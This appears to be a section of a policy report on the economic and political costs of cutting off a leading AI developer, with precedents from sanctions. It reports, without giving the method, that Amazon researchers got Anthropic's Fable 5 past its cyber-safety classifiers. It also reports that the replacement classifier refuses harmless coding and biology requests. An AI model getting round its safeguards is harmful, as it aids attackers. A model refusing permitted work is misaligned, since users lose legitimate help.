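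The appeals court's reasoning could apply to Anthropic's replacements too. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the Pentagon came to see those limits as an obstacle, that reasoning would let it treat OpenAI as a supply-chain risk. Because the Pentagon has agreements with eight companies, it would find this easier to do than it did with Anthropic.

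## What AI growth is worth to governments in output, taxes and share prices

Governments gain more from AI developers than software for their armed forces. Data centres add to national output, staff and investors pay tax, and rising share prices encourage households to spend. An official considering cutting off a project's supplies would have to expect some loss of output, tax revenue and household spending. But most of the figures for these gains describe the whole AI industry, and a cutoff would hit one developer.

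### Investment counted in output

Patro and Rubinton (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* that investment in AI-related categories contributed significantly to US growth in the first nine months of 2025. For a newer estimate from the Federal Reserve Board, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) added up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. By their method, AI contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 per cent annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). That is just over a third of the total. Without the subtraction for imports, which was 0.45 points, the share would have been about 56 per cent.

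The economists subtract imports because gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces. If an American firm buys $100 million of servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, so GDP does not change. Rubinton gave ColoradoBiz the example of a shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, adding about $500 to American GDP.

Estimates of AI's contribution to growth in 2025 depend heavily on the method. Analysts at TD Securities calculated that AI added essentially nothing to US growth that year after subtracting imports, according to FXStreet's *US GDP*. In the fourth quarter, AI investment added 0.7 percentage points, but AI-related imports subtracted 1.3. Soto and colleagues also found that the net effect varied a lot from quarter to quarter, and they warn that there is no agreed definition of AI spending. Their software category,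 for instance, includes a lot of spending unrelated to AI.

None of these figures measures what the country would lose if the spending stopped. A category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. If spending on computers makes up 1 per cent of GDP and grows by 10 per cent in a quarter, it adds about 0.4 percentage points to annualised growth. If the spending then stays at its new level, it adds nothing to growth, even though nobody has lost a job, and if it falls, it reduces growth.

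The level of spending is therefore a better guide to the possible loss. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) reports an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, an average of about 3.6 per cent of GDP a year. If that spending fell by a quarter, and half of the lost purchases would have been imports, output would fall directly by about 0.45 per cent.

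Most of the measurable gain so far has come from building AI. Soto and colleagues found that productivity grew faster in industries more exposed to AI, but that the gap had not widened much. They point out that new technologies have often taken years to raise productivity, so a government could come to depend on AI much more than these figures indicate.

Other countries' governments also depend on the American boom. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80 per cent higher than a year earlier. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) raised its growth forecasts for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand because they supply AI hardware. These countries would bear part of the cost of an American cutoff that they had not chosen.

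### Taxes and household wealth

AI developers may pay little corporate tax while they are losing money, and companies that build data centres can immediately deduct much of the cost of their equipment from taxable profit. For now, governments collect more tax from these companies' employees and shareholders.

California is especially exposed because it taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, up to 13.3 per cent. In November 2025 the state's Legislative Analyst's Office linked a surge in income-tax receipts to enthusiasm for AI, which had raised share prices and the pay of technology workers. It still forecast a deficit of almost $18 billion for 2026–27 and warned that the gains might not last.

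This kind of revenue can depend on a single developer. If Californians who work for or invest in one AI company received $50 billion of income from its shares in a year, the state would collect up to $6.65 billion in tax. If a cutoff halved the share price before they sold, the state would lose about half of that revenue. California couldn't vote on a federal cutoff, but it would have a strong reason to lobby against one.

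Texas has no personal income tax, so it gains mostly through sales and property taxes, and it has given up some of this revenue to attract the industry. Its sales-tax exemption for data centres costs $3.2 billion over two years, according to a weak source, LeoDex's *Texas ends data center subsidies, demands grid infrastructure funding*. Towns can still do well. Oracle representatives say Abilene will collect about $30 million a year, even after a tax reduction, from the campus that Oracle is building there for OpenAI (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project*). Abilene's sales-tax revenue through May was 34 per cent higher than the previous year's.

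Share prices also affect governments through household spending, because people tend to spend more when their investments rise. *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, estimated that GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if real household wealth stopped growing in 2026. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index between June and December would be enough to stop it growing. The lost GDP growth would be close to the 0.73 points that Soto and colleagues attribute to AI investment, so officials have as much reason to worry about share prices as about that investment.

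### How a fall in AI would spread

In October 2026 the IMF described a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI's profits or in the productivity gains expected from it. World output would be 1.1 per cent lower by 2028 and US output 1.8 per cent lower, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). 凤凰网, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, gives a loss of up to 1.3 percentage points from global growth in 2028 alone. The two global figures are hard to reconcile, so both are rough guides. The IMF did not say how likely the scenario was.

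Share prices would fall first, so households would feel poorer and spend less, and companies would invest less. Firms that had borrowed to build data centres would struggle to repay, which would make lenders more cautious with other borrowers. Jason Wu of the IMF said that "the revenue commitments in the future may not materialize", which would hurt suppliers with large order backlogs. Asian exports would also fall. Trade in AI goods grew by 29 per cent between 2023 and 2025, compared with 8.3 per cent for world trade as a whole.

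The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) reports the IMF's view that AI-linked companies now make up a large part of both the stock and credit markets. On the day the IMF published its forecasts, investors were selling AI shares across Asia, and South Korea's main index closed 5.5 per cent lower, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The bonds of CoreWeave and similar firms also fell that week, and two Australian data-centre companies postponed their share offerings.

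The outcome may well be milder than a general financial crisis. Moody's chief credit officer said the largest cloud companies had entered the boom with plenty of cash. Petya Koeva Brooks, the IMF's deputy research director, thought even this scenario was unlikely to cause a global recession.

Still, 1.8 per cent of a $31 trillion economy is about $560 billion, much more than any supplier would lose. If a cutoff had a one in four chance of starting such a slump, that risk alone would add about $140 billion to the cutoff's expected cost to the United States.

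But the IMF also lists an AI system running out of control, or a devastating cyberattack carried out with AI, among the events that could destroy confidence, and a government might impose a cutoff to prevent such an event. If leaving the project alone carried a 15 per cent chance of an accident that would start the slump anyway, and the cutoff removed that risk, the cutoff would raise the chance of a slump only from 15 to 25 per cent. The extra expected cost would then be $56 billion, and a government that counted the full $140 billion against acting would be too reluctant to act.

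### Losing one developer is not losing the industry

If one developer lost its computing power, its suppliers could rent many of the chips to others, and many of its customers would move to other models. If the developer accounted for a fifth of AI's 0.73-point contribution to growth, or about 0.15 points, and other companies picked up 70 per cent of that activity, the direct loss would be less than 0.05 points, too small to stand out in quarterly statistics.

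The indirect loss could be much larger. Investors might take the cutoff as a sign that governments would act against other developers too, or that the technology was more dangerous than they had assumed. Their reaction would depend partly on the reason officials gave. If the company was cut off for a breach that only it had committed, investors would have less reason to sell shares in the others.

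The Trump administration has interfered with individual developers several times without causing a slump. Anthropic withdrew models under export controls imposed in June, and said on 30 June that officials had cleared it to restore them. The administration also delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI could offer a 5% stake to the US government* (2026). In October the IMF still expected the American economy to grow by 2.3 per cent in 2026. But these restrictions were short and applied only to particular models, and both companies kept their computing capacity.

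The White House has been much more protective of the industry as a whole. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. When Texas's incoming governor promised to stop approving data centres, Trump said he would work with states that wanted them, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026).

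### The treasury's share of chip sales to China

Export controls on AI chips cut off supplies to Chinese developers, and since 2025 the US government has arranged to be paid when it relaxes them.

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain weaker chips sold to China, designed to meet earlier restrictions, in return for export licences. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet issued a regulation to implement the arrangement. In December Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, for a 25 per cent share.

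The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which made a direct charge legally doubtful. In January 2026 the administration instead put a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. Chips made in Taiwan and bound for China would pass through the United States for testing, and the government would collect the tariff when they arrived.

Nvidia said in February 2026 that it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China under the new licences. Even if sales reached $10 billion a year, the government's 25 per cent share would be $2.5 billion, or about 0.05 per cent of federal revenue. That is a poor reason to permit a sale that officials believe would endanger the country. The arrangement matters more as a precedent, because the government now loses money whenever it refuses a licence. The official who negotiated the payment may also care more about it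 than its size justifies.

### OpenAI's offer of a 5 per cent stake

A shareholding would give the government a much larger direct interest. On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company (relayed in Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*). At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion. CNBC had reported in June that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025.

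Under the reported plan, other leading American developers, such as Anthropic, Google and Meta, would give stakes of the same size to a government fund. None was known to have agreed, and it was unclear whether the government's shares would carry voting rights. The plan would probably need approval from Congress, according to Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*. Trump has called such stakes "a beautiful thing", and his administration already holds 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel.

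If the government owned shares in OpenAI alone, a cutoff that halved the company's value would cost it about $21 billion. A fund that also owned shares in OpenAI's rivals would lose less. Suppose the cutoff lowered OpenAI's value by $400 billion and raised its competitors' combined value by $300 billion. With 5 per cent of each company, the government would lose $20 billion on OpenAI and gain $15 billion on the others, for a net loss of $5 billion. Owning shares in all the developers would therefore do little to protect any one of them from a cutoff, but it would give the government a reason to oppose rules that lowered the value of them all.

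Voting shares might also make some cutoffs unnecessary, since the government could press for changes as a shareholder, though a 5 per cent stake would not give it control. The plan reportedly resembles the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a share of its earnings each year. If millions of voters received dividend cheques that depended on AI profits, elected officials would find it harder to restrict the industry.

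### Texas stops connecting data centres

Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, spent about a decade attracting business to the state, and in November 2025 he called it the epicentre of AI development. On 3 August 2026 he ordered regulators to stop approving new data-centre connections to the main Texas grid until they had audited every project, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

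Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that more than 1,800 projects were waiting to connect to the grid, about 90 per cent of them data centres. They had asked for a total of 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand. Much of this was speculative. The head of the state's utility commission had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". According to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), the order did not affect data centres that were already running, and it may not have covered sites with their own power plants or those in the roughly 50 counties outside the main grid. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centres faced delays.

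On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. Campaigners soon found that the state's environmental agency was still approving some construction permits. The agency suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system. Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had dismissed his audit as a ploy to save his job. The agency resumed normal permit reviews in mid-November, before the grid operator reported its findings. One of the first permits went to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre.

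The November decision covered environmental permits, although Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* treats it as the end of the whole freeze. In early December, the grid operator was still due to finish its audit by the 10th and discuss it with regulators on the 17th, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised her own moratorium.

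The pause is good evidence that a government can put growth second when voters object to its local effects. In a Gallup poll in May, seven in ten Americans disapproved of data centres being built in their communities, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). But Texas gave up little that it already had. It kept the revenue from existing sites, and some of the delayed projects would never have gone ahead. The state has also shown no sign of wanting to cut off an operating data centre because of what its tenant does there. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users to accept disconnection, but only during a grid emergency.

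The threat was a very effective way to get information. Before the pause, the utility commission asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 replied. Once Abbott made a grid connection depend on answering, 95 per cent of the projects in the audit responded, even though the new survey had more than 250 questions. Losing its connection would have hurt a developer far more than answering. When the grid operator then asked for permission to publish the answers, with no penalty for refusing, only six of more than 400 projects had agreed by 3 December.

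### Whether taxpayers should stand behind AI debts

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would make it easier to finance AI chips. After an outcry she said she had used the wrong word and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Altman wrote the next day that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States.

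A guarantee would lower the interest lenders charge, because the government would repay them if the borrower could not. Supporters of public help argue that this would let the country build computing capacity faster than its rivals. The main objection is that investors would keep the profits if AI succeeded, while the public would pay if it failed. Lenders would also have less reason to check whether a borrower could repay, so they would fund more bad projects.

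David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, rejected a federal bailout for a different reason. He argued that the United States had at least five major developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. The same argument would make cutting off one developer easier to accept. The argument is weaker if several fail together, as they might in the slump the IMF describes, and it would not apply if one developer were far ahead of the others.

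A guarantee would also make cutting off the borrower more expensive for the government. Suppose the government had guaranteed $100 billion of a developer's data-centre debt. If a cutoff made the developer default and lenders recovered 60 per cent by selling or renting out the equipment, the treasury would owe them $40 billion. The cutoff in the earlier example cost the government imposing it $20 billion, so adding this guarantee would triple the cost to $60 billion. The developer would know this and have more reason to think the government was bluffing.

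Refusing guarantees in advance avoids that bill, but officials could still decide on a bailout in a crisis. If a developer's failure could also bring down its lenders and suppliers, a rescue might look cheaper than the slump. Investors who expect a rescue will lend more freely now, whatever the White House says about bailouts.

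## What customers lose when a model is withdrawn

If suppliers or governments cut off an AI project, its customers would feel the effects within hours, though they have no say in the decision. How much they would lose depends on how closely they have built their work around the project's models and what else they could use.

### How a firm comes to depend on one model

Much of a customer's dependence on a model comes from small adjustments. Programmers reword their prompts, the instructions they give the model, until the answers are good. Another model may do worse with the same wording. Programmers also connect the model to the firm's other software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that a sales platform or coding tool may send requests to a model indirectly, through an alias or a rule that always picks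 the newest version.

Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their own policies, promises to customers, limits on handling data, testing procedures and any industry rules before moving work to a different model. In a bank or hospital, those checks could take longer than the programming needed to switch.

Staff may also lose the skills a model replaces, and a firm where this has happened cannot simply return to its old methods when the model is withdrawn. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When doctors there worked without the AI, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before the clinics adopted it. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

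Switching to another model usually costs a customer much less than having no frontier model. Suppose a firm gets $10 million of value a month from the best model. Adapting to the second-best model takes a month, during which the firm spends $2 million on engineering and gets half the usual value. Afterwards it gets $9 million a month. Over six months, the switch costs the firm $12 million. If it instead lost every frontier model and could get only $4 million a month from older tools and extra staff, it would lose $36 million over the same six months. After that it would lose $6 million a month, compared with $1 million if it had switched.

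### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. The public version, Fable 5, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that protect software and infrastructure. About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had access, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*.

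Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic shareholder and supplier that also sells rival models, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) cites sources familiar with Amazon who said Jassy had raised the flaw on a White House call about something else and was worried about every developer's models. According to a Politico report relayed in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. Neither account shows that Amazon meant to hurt a competitor, and as a shareholder it stood to lose from a ban.

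Officials spent much of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Amodei argued that they had misunderstood the flaw. That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national in any country, including Anthropic's own staff, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

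The legal basis was new. Officials had long treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so customers had little reason to expect that a licence rule could remove a model overnight. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk.

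On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### What ended the ban

New safeguards and promises to the government were probably the main reasons the withdrawal ended. Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the technique reported by Amazon in more than 99 per cent of cases (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). According to Thubron's *White House warms to Anthropic after replacing "weirdo" Dario Amodei in talks*, technical staff on both sides had discussed what evidence would reassure the White House.

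In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that he kept the right to restore the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also publicly promised the government earlier access to important new models and computing capacity for testing them. There may have been other terms, since Mint's *Why America's AI policy mustn’t be opaque* complained that the agreements were largely a mystery.

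Anthropic's own tests raise doubts about how much the new classifier achieved. Several weaker models, including some from other developers, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the one demonstration attack in Amazon's report. The company had an obvious interest in playing the flaw down, but if its results are right, attackers had gained very little from the flaw, and the main lasting change was the government's closer involvement in Anthropic's releases.

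Customers and allies pushed for the ban to end, but it is unclear what they achieved. Within two days, more than 100 security experts and company leaders had asked the government to lift it, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026). At a G7 summit on 17 June, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that sharing AI models was in both sides' interest, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could cut off access overnight. The summit ended without a deal, and Washington turned down a request for a bilateral exemption, according to Clubic.

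The pressure may have made officials hurry. They also had their own reason to, because the ban conflicted with a government programme to sell American AI systems to allies, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out. But American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad. Semafor reported that one of the government's worries was that some partners were too close to China.

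### Why most customers lost little

The public had been using Fable 5 for only three days, so few firms could have rebuilt their work around it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which could do much of the same work. Customers didn't need a new contract to switch to it, and some had to change little more than the model name in a settings file.

Customers' loss can be roughly estimated from their later spending. Fable 5 went on to account for 11 per cent of spending on Anthropic's products among the roughly 70,000 American companies whose payments Ramp handles, according to Ramp data reported by the Ukrainian outlet Channel 24. Anthropic's revenue was running at around $50 billion a year in June. At that share, its customers would have spent about $270 million on Fable 5 during the 18 days it was unavailable. If an older model would have done the work less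 well at half the price, the improvement was worth at least the $135 million difference to them. This estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude, because customers might have adopted a new model slowly and Ramp's data on individual models leave out large corporations.

Legion, a San Jose startup whose software drafts legal documents, claimed much more serious harm. It sued the government and called its injury "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to TechSpot. Legion said its competitors would gain a lasting advantage, but Anthropic had withdrawn the model from them as well. Legion also said that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 with nationality checks that excluded Legion's Canadian developers. That would have put Legion at a disadvantage, but the claim conflicts with Anthropic's statement that it suspended the model for everyone until July.

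The organisations using Mythos 5 lost a model that is hard to replace. Anthropic says no other model is as good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Without it, some flaws in power, water and hospital systems may have gone undetected for longer, though there are no public figures for that harm.

Some of the loss continued after Fable 5 came back. The new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one and passes them to Opus 4.8. Users also complained that the model refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board.

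Cutting off Anthropic's supplies could be far worse for the same customers, because they could lose every Claude model, including Opus 4.8. They would have to switch to other developers, who may have no spare capacity during a chip shortage. If those developers took over Anthropic's chips, they would need time to adapt their models to any that were unfamiliar.

### A retirement, an outage and a national ban

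When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested that they preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some had come to treat it as a companion. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying customers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite more protests, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

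GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o on most tests, but that did not console people who missed GPT-4o's personality. Rankings of models by ability can therefore overstate how easily one model can replace another.

Even a short cloud outage can be costly. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted many websites and apps for about 15 hours. CyberCube, a company that models risks for insurers, estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. Many policies pay nothing for the first few hours of an outage, so total losses were probably higher. Most customers had little choice but to wait, because moving their systems elsewhere would have taken longer than the repair.

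The closest measurement of what workers lose when a model is withdrawn comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose sharply.

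The same economists later studied more than 36,000 programmers and got more mixed results. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. The models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so these results probably understate what programmers would lose now.

### How replaceable the best models are

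Many firms already use models from more than one developer. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37 per cent used five or more models, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. A firm that has signed a contract with a second developer and passed its security checks can switch much faster than one starting from nothing.

But few firms switch developers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in 2025 that only 11 per cent of the companies it surveyed had done so in the past year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same developer. Some of these may have stayed because they were satisfied. Respondents to an Andreessen Horowitz survey said switching was getting harder as they built agents, because a new model can disrupt any step of a long task.

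Customers could also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2026 that the best of these trail the best closed models by about four months. On that estimate, a customer that lost every closed model would lose only about four months of progress in general ability, though perhaps much more on its own tasks.

A government order cannot remove an open-weight model from a machine that already has it. But the model still needs chips to run, and the largest models need many. AI Central's newsletter *Investor and Informant* says that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, has 744 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The newsletter also says that several Chinese developers relied heavily on Claude's answers to train their models. If that is true, cutting off Anthropic for a long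 time would also slow the development of some substitutes.

The leading model changes often. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released a new flagship between 12 and 24 November 2025. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it was the most powerful model widely available to consumers. On 24 July the company introduced Opus 5, which it described as nearly as capable, at half the price. Sečkár reports in *Lacnejší model Anthropicu predbehol jeho vlajkovú loď*, a blog post written with AI assistance, that within a month the companies in Ramp's data were spending more on Opus 5 than on Fable 5.

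This suggests that many customers do not need the best model for most of their work. But Opus 5 and Fable 5 are both made by Anthropic, so cutting off its supplies could remove both.

### When customers' losses become political pressure

A large loss can produce little pressure if it falls on many people who each lose a little. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a million people lose $100 each, they lose $100 million in total, but none of them has reason to spend more than $100 on a campaign, and each can hope that others will do the work. If ten firms lose $5 million each, the total is half as large, but each firm could sensibly pay a lobbyist $500,000 for a one-in-five chance of getting its money back.

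The June ban broadly fits this pattern. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but the organised campaign came from security specialists and company leaders. Large organisations were also the first to regain access to Mythos 5. Officials may have chosen them because they were easier to vet, so their early access is weak evidence that lobbying worked.

The GPT-4o protests show that scattered users can sometimes get a withdrawn model back. But OpenAI depended on their subscriptions and could restore the old model fairly cheaply. A government that has banned a model on security grounds has no subscriptions to lose, and it may think that giving in would be dangerous.

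Large firms may not always use their political influence to oppose a cutoff. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman argued that people who can easily leave a failing organisation have less reason to stay and complain. A bank with contracts for four developers' models can move its work to another developer if one is banned, while a small firm that depends on a single model may have to go to court, as Legion did. As long as several developers offer similar models, the most influential customers may therefore have less need than others to fight a ban. They would fight much harder if one project pulled far ahead of the rest.

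Foreign customers can buy elsewhere, and their governments can lobby for them, even though they cannot vote in American elections. Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 within a day of the ban, and its shares closed 33 per cent higher the following Monday, according to AI Central. Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) argued that the ban had strengthened the case for governments to develop their own AI, probably on top of open Chinese models. If they did, American developers would lose sales, and the next American ban would do those countries less harm, so Washington would have less leverage over them.

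## Sanctions and cutoffs that hurt the side imposing them

No government has yet cut off a leading AI developer's chips, cloud capacity or electricity, but governments have often imposed sanctions and trade bans that hurt their own firms or allies. They soon backed down in some of these disputes but put up with the losses for years in others.

### Where the sender backed down

On 6 April 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska and several companies he controlled, including Rusal. Rusal was the world's second-largest aluminium producer and made about 6 per cent of the world's supply. Manufacturers could not quickly find that much metal elsewhere, and the price of aluminium rose by about a third in two weeks. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2018) later told the Senate that Rusal's subsidiaries in the United States, Ireland, Sweden, Jamaica and Guinea would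 have faced imminent closure if the department had not licensed them to keep trading.

Seventeen days into the sanctions, the Treasury gave Rusal's customers until October to wind down their business with the company, and said it would consider relief if Deripaska gave up control. It lifted the sanctions on Rusal on 27 January 2019, almost ten months after imposing them. The official reason was that Deripaska had agreed to cut his stake in Rusal's parent company, En+, from about 70 per cent to 44.95 per cent. He could vote no more than 35 per cent of En+'s shares, and he remained under sanctions.

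These were real concessions, and the Treasury said it had always aimed to reduce Deripaska's ownership and end his control. But the first relief came months before he gave up anything, so the damage to factories in friendly countries probably explains that part of the retreat. Many in Congress thought the Treasury had settled for too little. A large majority of the House voted to keep the sanctions, but the measure failed in the Senate, according to Mondaq's *US indicates intent to de-list entities owned or controlled by Oleg Deripaska*.

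The US ban on sales to ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, was much closer to an input cutoff. ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea, and on 15 April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying it. ZTE could not build its products without American parts, and it reportedly had to stop operating, according to Baker McKenzie's *Commerce Department Terminates ZTE Denial Order Issued April 15, 2018*.

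The ban lasted 89 days. The official reason for lifting it, given in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), was that ZTE had paid a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow and accepted strict monitoring.

American suppliers suffered. ZTE said it had paid them about $2.3 billion in 2017, and one of them, the optical-parts maker Acacia Communications, had earned about 30 per cent of its revenue from ZTE that year. President Trump mentioned ZTE's American purchases when he defended his decision to rescue the company, but $2.3 billion was only about 0.01 per cent of US output, too little to explain the decision. He also linked the rescue to trade talks with China and to his relationship with President Xi Jinping, and those probably mattered more.

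The ZTE ban also shows the limits of committing to a penalty in advance. According to *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018), an alert from the law firm Wiley, Commerce had written a suspended ban into the earlier settlement, to be activated if ZTE broke its terms. That should have made the threat very believable, but the president could still bargain the ban away after it took effect.

The Dutch government backed down in the dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner, though it had not cut off anyone's supplies. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law that no minister had used before, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). His order stopped Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, but allowed production to continue.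 The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) said that serious failings in the company's management threatened to deprive Europe of crucial technology.

China responded on 4 October by halting exports of Nexperia's finished products, according to Daily Sabah's *Netherlands suspends control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. The halt was a powerful threat because Nexperia sent about 70 per cent of its European-made chips to China for packaging. Carmakers warned that they were running low on chips, and Honda had to shut a factory in Mexico, according to AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025).

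Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after 50 days. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act, 19 November 2025* (2025) called this a constructive step in response to China's goodwill. China had begun to ease its export halt after a trade deal with the United States, so the Dutch probably wanted chip shipments to continue. A separate court order kept Nexperia's chief executive suspended, so the Dutch did not lose everything.

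The fourth sender did not carry out its threat. In June 2025 Trump fell out with Elon Musk and suggested cancelling his companies' federal contracts. Reuters reported that SpaceX held about $22 billion of these contracts and, citing sources, that the White House had ordered a review to prepare for possible retaliation. *Trump Threat to Pull Musk Contracts Imperils US Space Ambitions* (Grush, McBride and Pashankar, 2025) reported that Musk threatened in return to retire the Dragon spacecraft, which carries astronauts and cargo to the International Space Station. He withdrew that threat within hours.

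On 9 June an official asked the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies to fill in "scorecards" listing each SpaceX contract's value and any viable competitors, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) adds that the officials concluded the Defense Department and NASA could not do without most of the contracts. This account rests on unnamed sources, the government's stated purpose was to look for waste, and Trump and Musk also had political reasons to make peace. Still, the officials were asking about the cost to the sender (C) and its substitutes (s) from the earlier model of a threat, and the results strongly favoured SpaceX.

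### Where the parties bore the cost

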